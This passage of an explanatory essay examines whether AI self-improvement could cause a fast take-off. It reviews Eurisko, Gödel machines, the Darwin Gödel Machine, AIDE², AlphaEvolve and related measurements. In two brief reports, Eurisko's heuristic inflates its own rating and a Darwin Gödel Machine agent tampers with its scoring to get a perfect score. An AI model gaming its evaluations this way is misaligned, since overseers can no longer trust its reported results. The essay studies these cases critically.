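Ngo is not convinced by the reply, which he splits into two claims: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favored culture all along, and that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever simple changes make AI more capable. He gives the first a 50 percent chance and the second 30 percent, partly because researchers can spend years looking in the wrong direction while computing power builds up. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 15 percent. Ngo still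 moved only slightly towards fast take-off, because he thought an argument with this many layers shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. He also doubts that natural selection overlooked culture. Language is useless to the only animal that has it, but many kinds of altruism face a similar problem and evolved anyway, often by starting among relatives.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in 2021. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, it turned something like a chimpanzee into something like a human by adding a fairly small number of genes. He concluded that some small changes to a mind make it useful for a vast range of new problems, and that AI researchers might come across one. He also objected to the idea that something with 95 percent of an invention's parts should have a good share of its impact, pointing out that nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of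 the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's reply doesn't rule out such changes in AI, but it does weaken the argument that AI progress will be sudden because the human case was. In the same exchange, Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve steadily, speeding up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. The years since then have fit that prediction reasonably well, as AI became useful to its own developers well before it could replace them. This counts in Christiano's favor, although a sudden jump could still come later. Even his "slow" scenario is quick by most people's standards. He thought AI might take about a year to double its impact after matching humans, with later doublings taking less time.

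### Three routes in *From AGI to ASI*

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, ask how AI might go from the level of a typical person to well beyond large groups of experts. They distinguish three ways AI could improve itself and match each to a process in human evolution.

| Route | Human counterpart | Example in AI | Important difference |
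|---|---|---|---|
| Code and design | Genetic evolution | Better training methods or chip designs | Engineers and AI systems can change designs deliberately |
| Data | Cultural evolution | Proofs, tools and papers that later models learn from | Models can take in far more data than a person can read |
| Cooperation | Division of labor | Groups of agents that share out a task | Most agents today are not true specialists |

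The data route can work without any change of design. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by training on games it played against itself. Cooperation is a separate route because knowledge alone isn't enough. Even with every relevant textbook, Einstein might not have found general relativity if he'd had to farm all day.

This mapping makes the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky easier to follow. Hanson emphasized culture and cooperation, which accounted for most of the change in recent human history because genes change so slowly. Yudkowsky focused mainly on design, which an AI could change quickly. Genewein and colleagues agree that design could matter much more for AI than it has for *Homo sapiens*.

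The mapping from human evolution to AI is inexact in a few places. A paper about training methods can change how developers build the next model, whereas a textbook can't change its reader's genes. In AI, the data route therefore feeds into the design route. Yudkowsky expects this feedback, which is almost absent from human history, to cause an explosion. A model's weights don't fit neatly either, because they are learned like a person's memories but can be copied like genes.

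Evolution also tested every change automatically, by whether the organism left descendants. AI developers have to work out whether a change is an improvement, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that self-improvement could stall if this testing can't keep up. They leave open whether the process would take off or fizzle out.

### Applying the record to AI

Luck probably doesn't explain why humans evolved so quickly from *Australopithecus*. Our existence doesn't show that intelligence was likely to evolve, since only planets where it did have anyone to study how it happened. But Yudkowsky, drawing on Hanson's work, argues that the very improbable steps in our evolution should each have taken up a large share of Earth's history. If many burglars each have five hours to pick five locks, and each lock usually takes much longer than that, the few who succeed will on average have spent about the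 same time on each lock, even if some locks are ten times harder than others. Complex cells took about a billion years to evolve, which fits this pattern. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are far too short for such an improbable step.

It is harder to say where AI sits on this path. Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach ours, because evolution covered that last stretch relatively quickly. But AI hasn't developed in the same order. Programs beat the best human chess players without having anything like the general abilities of *Homo erectus*, as Yudkowsky noted in 2013, and today's models learned to write code by training on text, without first learning to make tools or find food. Steps that were hard for evolution may well be easy for AI, and vice versa.

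Human evolution counts against the view that every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware, since our brains are only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This evidence is weaker if culture explains much of the gap in ability between the two species, because the fourfold growth then produced a smaller gain in individual ability than it seems to have.

Human evolution provides almost no evidence about speed. With linear returns, the equation above gives exponential growth, but the doubling time depends on *b*, the effort that each unit of intelligence contributes per year. Hominins didn't redesign their own brains, so fossils can't be used to estimate *b*. An AI with the returns that Yudkowsky infers might double its ability every month or every thirty years, and finding out which would require measuring AI systems that work on AI.

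## Programs that rewrite their own code, from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Programs that change their own code have existed since the 1970s, so there is some direct evidence of what happens when an AI system works on itself. Several of these programs became much better at a task, such as designing fleets for a war game or fixing bugs. Good and Yudkowsky had in mind something more demanding, a program that also gets better at improving itself. A program that fixes more bugs than before meets that standard only if it now finds better changes than its old version would have found. The cleanest test, which researchers have rarely run, is to have both versions work on the same program with the same budget and compare the results.

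### Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, first at Carnegie Mellon University and later at Stanford. It grew out of his Automated Mathematician, which explored elementary mathematics by altering very short programs. One program checked whether two lists had the same length, a way of expressing that two numbers are equal. Hundreds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, determined which programs to alter and how. Lenat had written all the heuristics, and they became less useful as the Automated Mathematician moved away from the mathematics he had in mind.

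Eurisko could alter the heuristics too. It stored each one as a record of when it applies, what it does and how valuable it has been. A heuristic about heuristics might look for ones that usually wasted time but occasionally led to something good, and create narrower versions of them. Because it was stored the same way, it could also apply to itself. Eurisko gave higher ratings to versions that led to good results, and used them more.

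By Lenat's account, Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its own heuristics produced nothing good for the first five years. The Automated Mathematician had worked because its concepts were only a few lines long, so a small change often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics needed much longer programs, which small changes usually broke. Eurisko made progress only after Lenat switched to a new language for describing heuristics, in which small edits again had a decent chance of making sense.

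In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko's designs in a tournament of the role-playing game *Traveller*, in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships. Eurisko ran simulated battles night after night and revised its fleets and its rules for designing them. It won with nearly a hundred slow, heavily armored ships that carried many small weapons, and it won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. However, Lenat regularly reviewed the results and threw out bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit.

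The new design rules helped Eurisko find better ships, so it probably became somewhat better at improving, at least within that game. But no one compared the old and new rules on equal terms, and the gains didn't continue. For each new field, such as chip design, Lenat had to write in a lot of knowledge before Eurisko could do anything useful. He eventually decided this was the real bottleneck and turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Eurisko was also bad at rating its own rules. One heuristic got a very high rating by adding its name to the list of heuristics credited with other discoveries, and Lenat had to put a small part of the program off limits to the rest.

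### The Gödel machine

Eurisko kept a change if it seemed to work. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted certainty instead, and in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report from 2003, he described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. As he explains in *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, the machine starts with:

- axioms, or formal assumptions, that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever it knows about its environment
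- a utility function, which is a formal measure of success, such as total future reward
- a proof searcher, which works through pairs made up of a program and a possible proof

When the searcher finds a proof that running one of these programs would increase utility, the machine runs it. The program can rewrite any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher. The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to search, so the machine rejects a small improvement if its axioms imply that waiting for a bigger one would be better. If its axioms were true, a machine that rewrote its searcher would have proved that it was getting better at improving itself.

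Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because the proofs it needs are so hard to find. A few are easy. A mathematician can prove, for example, that a new sorting routine always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that a tool for running tests could help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on what its language model learned in training. Nobody can write axioms that capture this. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, show that no procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. Particular rewrites can still have proofs, but a machine that never finds one keeps its original code.

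A machine that acts only on what it can prove also faces a difficulty in building a successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. Ideally, it would first prove that everything the successor proves is true, which includes showing that the successor will never prove that 0 = 1. That amounts to proving that their shared axioms contain no contradiction, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove this about its own axioms. The machine could give such a proof for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. The theorem rules out this general guarantee, but it doesn't stop a machine from proving that a specific rewrite helps, and it doesn't apply to systems that rely on testing.

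### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold written in Python. The scaffold has two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or overwrites whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
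2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts tasks from a benchmark. On SWE-bench it starts with 10, goes on to 50 more if it can still edit code, and attempts another 140 if it looks like one of the best.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

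The choice of parent is random, but the odds depend on two things. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

*1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)*

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth gets about 0.05, so it is about a tenth as likely to become a parent. But once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05. The system therefore favors good agents without building only on the descendants of one of them.

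SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, which an agent must fix so that a set of tests passes. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The system ran for 80 iterations on each benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, mostly for testing the agents. It produced a new agent about every four hours on average, close to the generation time of the bacteria in Lenski's flasks.

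The table gives the best scores Zhang and colleagues report and the results of three runs in which they removed or changed part of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each agent edits only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

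Without the archive, a bad edit becomes the starting point for everything that follows, and the system made almost no progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, had scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The Polyglot figures somewhat overstate the gain because they come from the same 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The starting agent was also very basic. One of the main discoveries was a tool that replaces part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, a feature human programmers had already built into other coding agents. Other changes let the agent attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The final SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse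 than closed commercial ones.

In the run where the starting agent makes all the edits, the editor stays the same while the agents it edits can improve. That run still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two thirds of the improvement didn't require self-improvement. The other 11 points suggest that the edited agents had become better editors. Two other figures support this. About 51 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the starting agent did the editing. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, far above the 28 percent in the table.

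The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the run with the fixed editor cost only about $10,000, less than half as much as the other run. But it is decent evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine got better at improving itself, and not only at fixing bugs. Progress would accelerate only if the editor improved faster than the remaining changes became harder to find, and 80 iterations are too few to tell whether it does.

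In a side experiment with a different scoring rule, one agent got a perfect score by interfering with the measurement instead of solving the problem.

### The parts that stayed fixed

During the runs, the agents improved only their scaffolds, while the underlying language models stayed the same. A scaffold mostly helps a model make better use of the ability it already has. If a model solves a problem one time in five, it will solve it at least once in three attempts about half the time, so letting it retry and pick the best answer helps a lot. Retrying doesn't help with a problem the model never solves. Improvements of this kind eventually run out, and the remaining failures come from what the model doesn't know or can't work out.

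Zhang and colleagues also tried the finished scaffolds with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the original run, the best SWE-bench scaffold scored 59.5 percent, while the starting scaffold scored 19.0. So the improvements carried over, and the better model raised the score almost ten points above what 80 rounds of editing had achieved. With two Claude models in place of OpenAI's o3-mini, the Polyglot scaffold scored only about one point more than the starting scaffold. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalize, but it looks more like evidence that they were mostly specific to o3-mini.

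Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the code that trains its model, and say they didn't try this because training is expensive. Each round would also take much longer, because it would include a training run. The rules for keeping agents and choosing parents were fixed too, so an agent couldn't improve the search that produced it.

### How the archive differs from natural selection

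The comparison with Darwin is reasonable because in both cases changes build up over generations, and nobody proves in advance that a change will help. But mutations arise without regard to what would help the organism, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reads about a specific failure and tries to fix it. Its model also learned from a vast amount of human code, so it can reach in one step a solution that took programmers years to develop. These advantages probably explain why 80 attempts were enough, when Lenski's bacteria needed tens of thousands of generations for a much more modest improvement. The reliance on human code also makes the result weak evidence about what such a system could do once it can no longer draw on human ideas.

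The archive has no real equivalent in nature, where extinct lineages don't come back. It resembles Lenski's freezer, except that the system can restart from an old sample at any iteration. Natural selection lets successful lineages crowd out the others, but the Darwin Gödel Machine gives less weight to agents that already have many children, which protects unusual agents long enough to find out whether they lead to improvements.

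Each child has only one parent, as with Lenski's bacteria, so the system never combines useful changes from separate branches, even though software makes this possible.

The Darwin Gödel Machine needs a benchmark, which makes it more like a breeding program, where people choose which trait to measure, than like natural selection. The benchmark measures how well an agent fixes other people's code, in the hope that this skill also makes the agent good at fixing its own.

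### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes an agent that edits its own code so that gains in coding ability will, "hopefully", compound. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will go on improving. For example, an agent that makes five attempts at every task will score higher than one that makes a single attempt, but it may be no better at deciding what to change in its own code.

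The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how promising an agent is from the combined results of all its descendants. Cattle breeders similarly rate a bull by the milk yield of his daughters. This comes closer to measuring whether agents are getting better at improving themselves, though the descendants' scores still come from a benchmark.

Other systems let the agent edit more of the process. Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself during a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents can even change the procedure they use to make changes, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains. This removes one of the fixed parts, but it adds a risk Lenat would have recognized, that a bad edit to the procedure can spoil every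 later edit.

Names like these make it hard to tell how much a system does. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the same terms cover very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to AI that carries out AI research. They prefer to ask what a system improves and how much of the improvement loop runs without people.

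### AIDE²

In one of the most careful recent tests, the company Weco AI built AIDE², a system with two loops (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score until it has spent a fixed amount of money. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of AI agents. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent beats the best one so far on data that the inner agent never sees.

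Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were scored had beaten the best agent on the visible data. Without the hidden data, the system might have accepted many changes that didn't really help. The fixed budget also prevented agents from winning simply by using more resources.

In the main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, about one every two hours, and seven passed. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two of the seven came in the first six attempts, and the other five took another 79. This fits the usual pattern of easy gains coming first, although seven events are too few to show much. In two further runs, only two and four rewrites passed, respectively.

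The final agent divides its effort among several approaches, whereas the original always refined its best solution so far. It also replaces its full history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more money for further attempts. One new rule for choosing between solutions never changed a choice in the runs that Srikanth and colleagues checked. The rule resembles a harmless mutation that spreads because it sits next to a helpful one.

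They then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest puzzles, score) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning, average percentile from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
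| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code, average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting one, but its advantage over the human-designed agent is less certain. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are within the margin of error, and the weather result comes from three runs on a single task. The lead on ALE-Bench is solid, but the human-designed agent was a weak comparison there because it did no better than the stripped-down agent that AIDE² started from. All these figures come from Weco, which uses the human-designed agent in production. On a separate set of tasks, the share of solutions that looked fast in testing but failed to deliver in real use fell from 55 to 32 percent, although the system hadn't selected for this.

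The language models stayed fixed here too. A good scaffold could sometimes make up for a weaker model. With the final scaffold, Google's inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original scaffold and the same budget. But on MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5.

In the main run, Weco's human-designed agent proposed all 99 rewrites, and each accepted rewrite became the version it edited next. Despite the paper's title, this was not recursive in the usual sense, in which the improved system does the next round of improving. The run resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the starting agent makes all the edits. It shows that AI can improve a research agent, but not that the research agent can improve itself.

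Srikanth and colleagues address this with what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run and had two editors, the human-designed agent and the discovered agent itself, try to improve it further. Each editor had three runs of 50 steps. Only the editor differed, so this is very close to a clean test of whether the discovered agent was better at making improvements.

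The average final score was almost the same with the discovered agent as editor (0.780) as with the human-designed one (0.782). The discovered agent got near its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed one. With only three runs each, that difference could easily be luck, and Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much. AIDE² therefore became better at research tasks, but nobody yet knows whether it became better at improving research agents.

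### The "introspection threshold"

People decide what counts as an improvement in all of these systems. Eurisko depended on Lenat to throw out its bad ideas, and the newer systems depend on benchmarks that people chose. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think this is a symptom of a deeper limit. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others at least as complex. He reasoned that a machine needs both working parts and a description of those parts to copy itself.

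By analogy, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that an AI system can keep improving by itself only above an introspection threshold. Introspection here means that the system can simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs with access to their own full description exist, and they use his theorem to construct one that simulates itself. They credit today's language models, which lack complete access to their own weights, only with "quasi-introspection". They cite studies in which models that revise their own answers without outside feedback stop improving after a few rounds, or even get worse.

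The observation about feedback is important, but the threshold is much less certain. Kleene's theorem shows that self-simulating programs are possible, not that other programs must stop improving, and the paper acknowledges that its verdict on current models doesn't follow from the theorem alone. Evolution is a counterexample to such a general threshold. Lenski's bacteria couldn't simulate themselves, but they were still getting fitter after 60,000 generations because selection in the flask tested every change. Engineers also build better models every year without being able to simulate those models in their heads.

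Good tests may therefore matter more than introspection. But once agents solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it can't be used to distinguish a better agent from a slightly worse one, and somebody has to write a harder benchmark. If only people can do that, self-improvement can't go much faster than people can write new tests. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, makes a similar point in Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. He considers verification "the real gap" and warns that a system that can't evaluate its own work may stop after the first round.

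Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more optimistic. He told Schlak in July 2026 that there was about a 10 percent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. He co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build it, so he isn't a neutral forecaster.

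## AI systems that speed up the training of AI models

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² edit scaffolds but don't change the language model. AI can also work on the process that produces the model, such as the training code or the chips that run it. A faster process lets a company train the next model sooner, or train a larger one in the same time. AI is especially good at this work when a test can quickly score the result. A computer can time a program in seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good idea.

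### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a working program, which can be very basic, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

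1. It takes an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and asks a language model to propose a change.
2. It makes the change and runs the new program.
3. It scores the result, starting with easy tests so that it doesn't waste expensive ones on broken programs.
4. It stores the program and its scores in the database, and selects from there what to build on next, favoring high scores but keeping some variety.

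*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluation function acting as fitness. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, AlphaEvolve doesn't mutate at random. Its predecessor FunSearch needed millions of proposals from a small model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from better ones. When Novikov and colleagues limited it to a small model on one of their test problems, the results got worse. A better Gemini therefore makes AlphaEvolve better, but a feedback loop also requires AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini.

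An AI system called AlphaEvolve has slightly sped up the training of Google's Gemini by improving a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices (grids of numbers). It cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tile size, using half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers had been using, and the team tested the rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule that experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

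AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. When a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors go to waste. The new rule reduces this waste, recovering 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but other design software independently caught the same problem at a later stage.

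The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the faster kernel. Novikov and colleagues say that optimizing the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineers' work. The announcement has "weeks" instead of months, so the comparison is rough. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a similar saving, from months to two days, for work on the rules that decide which data to keep in fast memory.

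People still have to write the evaluation function, so much of the work moves from writing the program to writing the test for it. This can be slow. Google DeepMind could set up an experiment within hours for many mathematical problems, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions.

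Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes months. If each round took six months and cut training time by 1 percent, training would get about 2 percent faster per year. AlphaEvolve can make several such improvements per round, but it would need a great many to cause anything like an intelligence explosion.

### Why a faster part may hardly speed up the whole

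The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent follows from a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a component takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)*

A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast needs 18.7 percent less time. Since this reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up about

*0.01 ÷ 0.187 ≈ 5.3 percent*

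of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, training would have become less than 6 percent faster.

The table shows the overall speed-up for components of different sizes.

| Component's share of total time | Component 1.23 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
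| 90% | 1.20 | 3.08 | 8.47 | 10.00 |

In the first row, going from 4 times to 50 times as fast makes almost no difference because the remaining 95 percent of the work takes as long as before.

A 1 percent saving would shorten a three-month training run by about 22 hours. AlphaEvolve would need 69 separate improvements of this size to halve the run's length. Training is also only part of a generation, the time between one model and the next. If training takes up half of that time, a 1 percent saving shortens the generation by half a percent.

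The 0.7 percent gain in computing capacity is also small compared with what a company can buy. A company that doubles its capacity every two years adds that much about once a week. Still, the gain cost little, and it lasts for as long as Google uses the rule.

AI can work on every component of training at once, and if all of them became 23 percent faster, so would the whole process. This argument works well for training code, which consists of many kernels that an AI system could optimize in the same way. It's less convincing for parts of the process that aren't code. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much more of the company's code.

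### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much simpler system called autoresearch. A coding agent edits a single file containing the code that trains a small language model. Each trial trains the model for the same fixed time, which has the same purpose as the fixed budget in AIDE². The agent then checks one number, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the number falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

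Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, Fortune (2026) reports. That is about one experiment every four minutes. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post based on Karpathy's account, adds that the agent worked on a 12-layer model and that the changes also helped a 24-layer one. Karpathy measures progress by how long it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Together, the 20 changes cut this time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11 percent, an average of about 0.6 percent per change.

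This was a good result for two days of unattended work, especially since Karpathy had already tuned the code himself. But earlier changes had saved more time. Training took 3.04 hours on January 29, 2026, according to the documentation of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small models, and those changes cut that time by a third within about six weeks.

Critics objected that most of the changes adjusted settings such as the learning rate, and that ordinary tuning software would have found them faster. Karpathy replied that a second round, which cut training time to 1.65 hours, included some changes to the model's architecture. However, he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project where people compete to train a small model as quickly as possible. The agent was therefore partly relying on ideas people had already found, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

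Autoresearch is also not recursive. The agent relied on a model far more capable than the one it was improving, so training the small model faster didn't improve the agent. Recursion would require improving the training of the agent's own model, where a full trial takes weeks or months instead of minutes. Developers get around this by testing ideas on small models and using the ones that also work on large models. The transfer from 12 layers to 24 is encouraging, but a frontier model is far larger than either.

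### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic runs a similar test every time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

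The task stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that Claude got much better at optimizing code. In less than a year, it went from somewhat below the human result to far above it. But the human result reflects at most one working day of effort, so we can't infer from it how fast an expert could make the code in a month.

Anthropic warns in a footnote that Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speed-up. A company that spends enormous sums on training would be unlikely to use code that could be made 52 times faster, so the same model would achieve a far smaller speed-up on the company's real training code.

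Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose that researchers spend half their time waiting for training code to run. If the code runs 3 times as fast, their research goes 1.5 times as fast. If the code runs 52 times as fast, their research goes 1.96 times as fast. The improvement from Opus 4's 3-fold speedup to Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup would therefore make their research only another 31 percent faster.

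The task also leaves out much of what researchers do. Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success in advance, so Claude didn't have to decide what was worth optimizing or judge whether the checks covered everything that matters. Such checks can miss a lot. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in a version of SWE-bench.

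### How much room is left

Each second, a chip can perform only so many operations and move only so much data in and out of memory. A kernel that runs at 50 percent of this limit can therefore become at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it is. If each round of work removes half of the remaining gap, the kernel goes from 50 percent of the limit to 75, then 87.5, then about 94. The first round makes it 1.5 times as fast as before, the second 1.17 times and the third 1.07 times.

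*KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark for rewriting kernels to suit new chips, describes an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 that had to speed up a matrix multiplication on an Apple M4 chip. It started with simple code that ran at 0.4 percent of the speed of an expert-written kernel. After several failed attempts, it reached 37 percent, then 80 percent, and finally 93.5 percent, more than 230 times the starting speed.

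In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), agents made three kernels 4.6, 14.0 and 21.3 times as fast. The speedups differed mainly because some kernels started further from their estimated minimum running times than others. All three ended up taking between 1.11 and 1.25 times the estimated minimum, so further work could make them at most 25 percent faster.

The size of a speed-up therefore depends as much on the starting point as on the AI. This probably explains much of the variation in companies' published figures. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system wrote kernels that ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as versions in PyTorch, a standard toolkit that isn't tailored to each task. Google DeepMind says that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's own gain for Gemini was 1 percent, probably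 because its code had far less room for improvement than Klarna's.

But the hardware limit applies to one calculation on one chip, and a different calculation may do the same job with less work. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. That is only 2 percent fewer, but other changes of method have saved far more. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware in the least time. By one estimate, the training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, halving roughly every nine months. Faster kernels alone couldn't have done this, and nobody knows how much more time better methods could save.

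A skeptic about fast take-off can therefore cite the hardware limit only for kernels. Progress in training methods depends on whether AI can find new ones faster than they become harder to find. If AI mostly uses up the easy ones sooner, growth would speed up only temporarily, a case that Cunningham and colleagues model formally.

### Whether discoveries are speeding up in public

If AI were already finding better algorithms much faster than people do, public records should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for changes in the rate of discovery in three fields since about January 2026. It counts all discoveries, not only those credited to AI. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

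The acceleration is clearest in the disclosure of software security flaws. Developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Adjusted for the partial year, these rates are about eight and eleven times those of 2025. AI is credited with finding many of the new flaws in both projects but only 1.3 percent of Microsoft's, although Microsoft's rate also rose about 2.5-fold. The acceleration is smaller for severe flaws and for those that attackers have exploited.

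METR thinks that mathematics has probably accelerated as well, though this is harder to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI also helped settle three questions from well-known lists of open problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which turned out to be false in three or more dimensions. METR calls these results weak evidence because there are so few of them.

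For algorithms, which matter most for self-improvement, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series:

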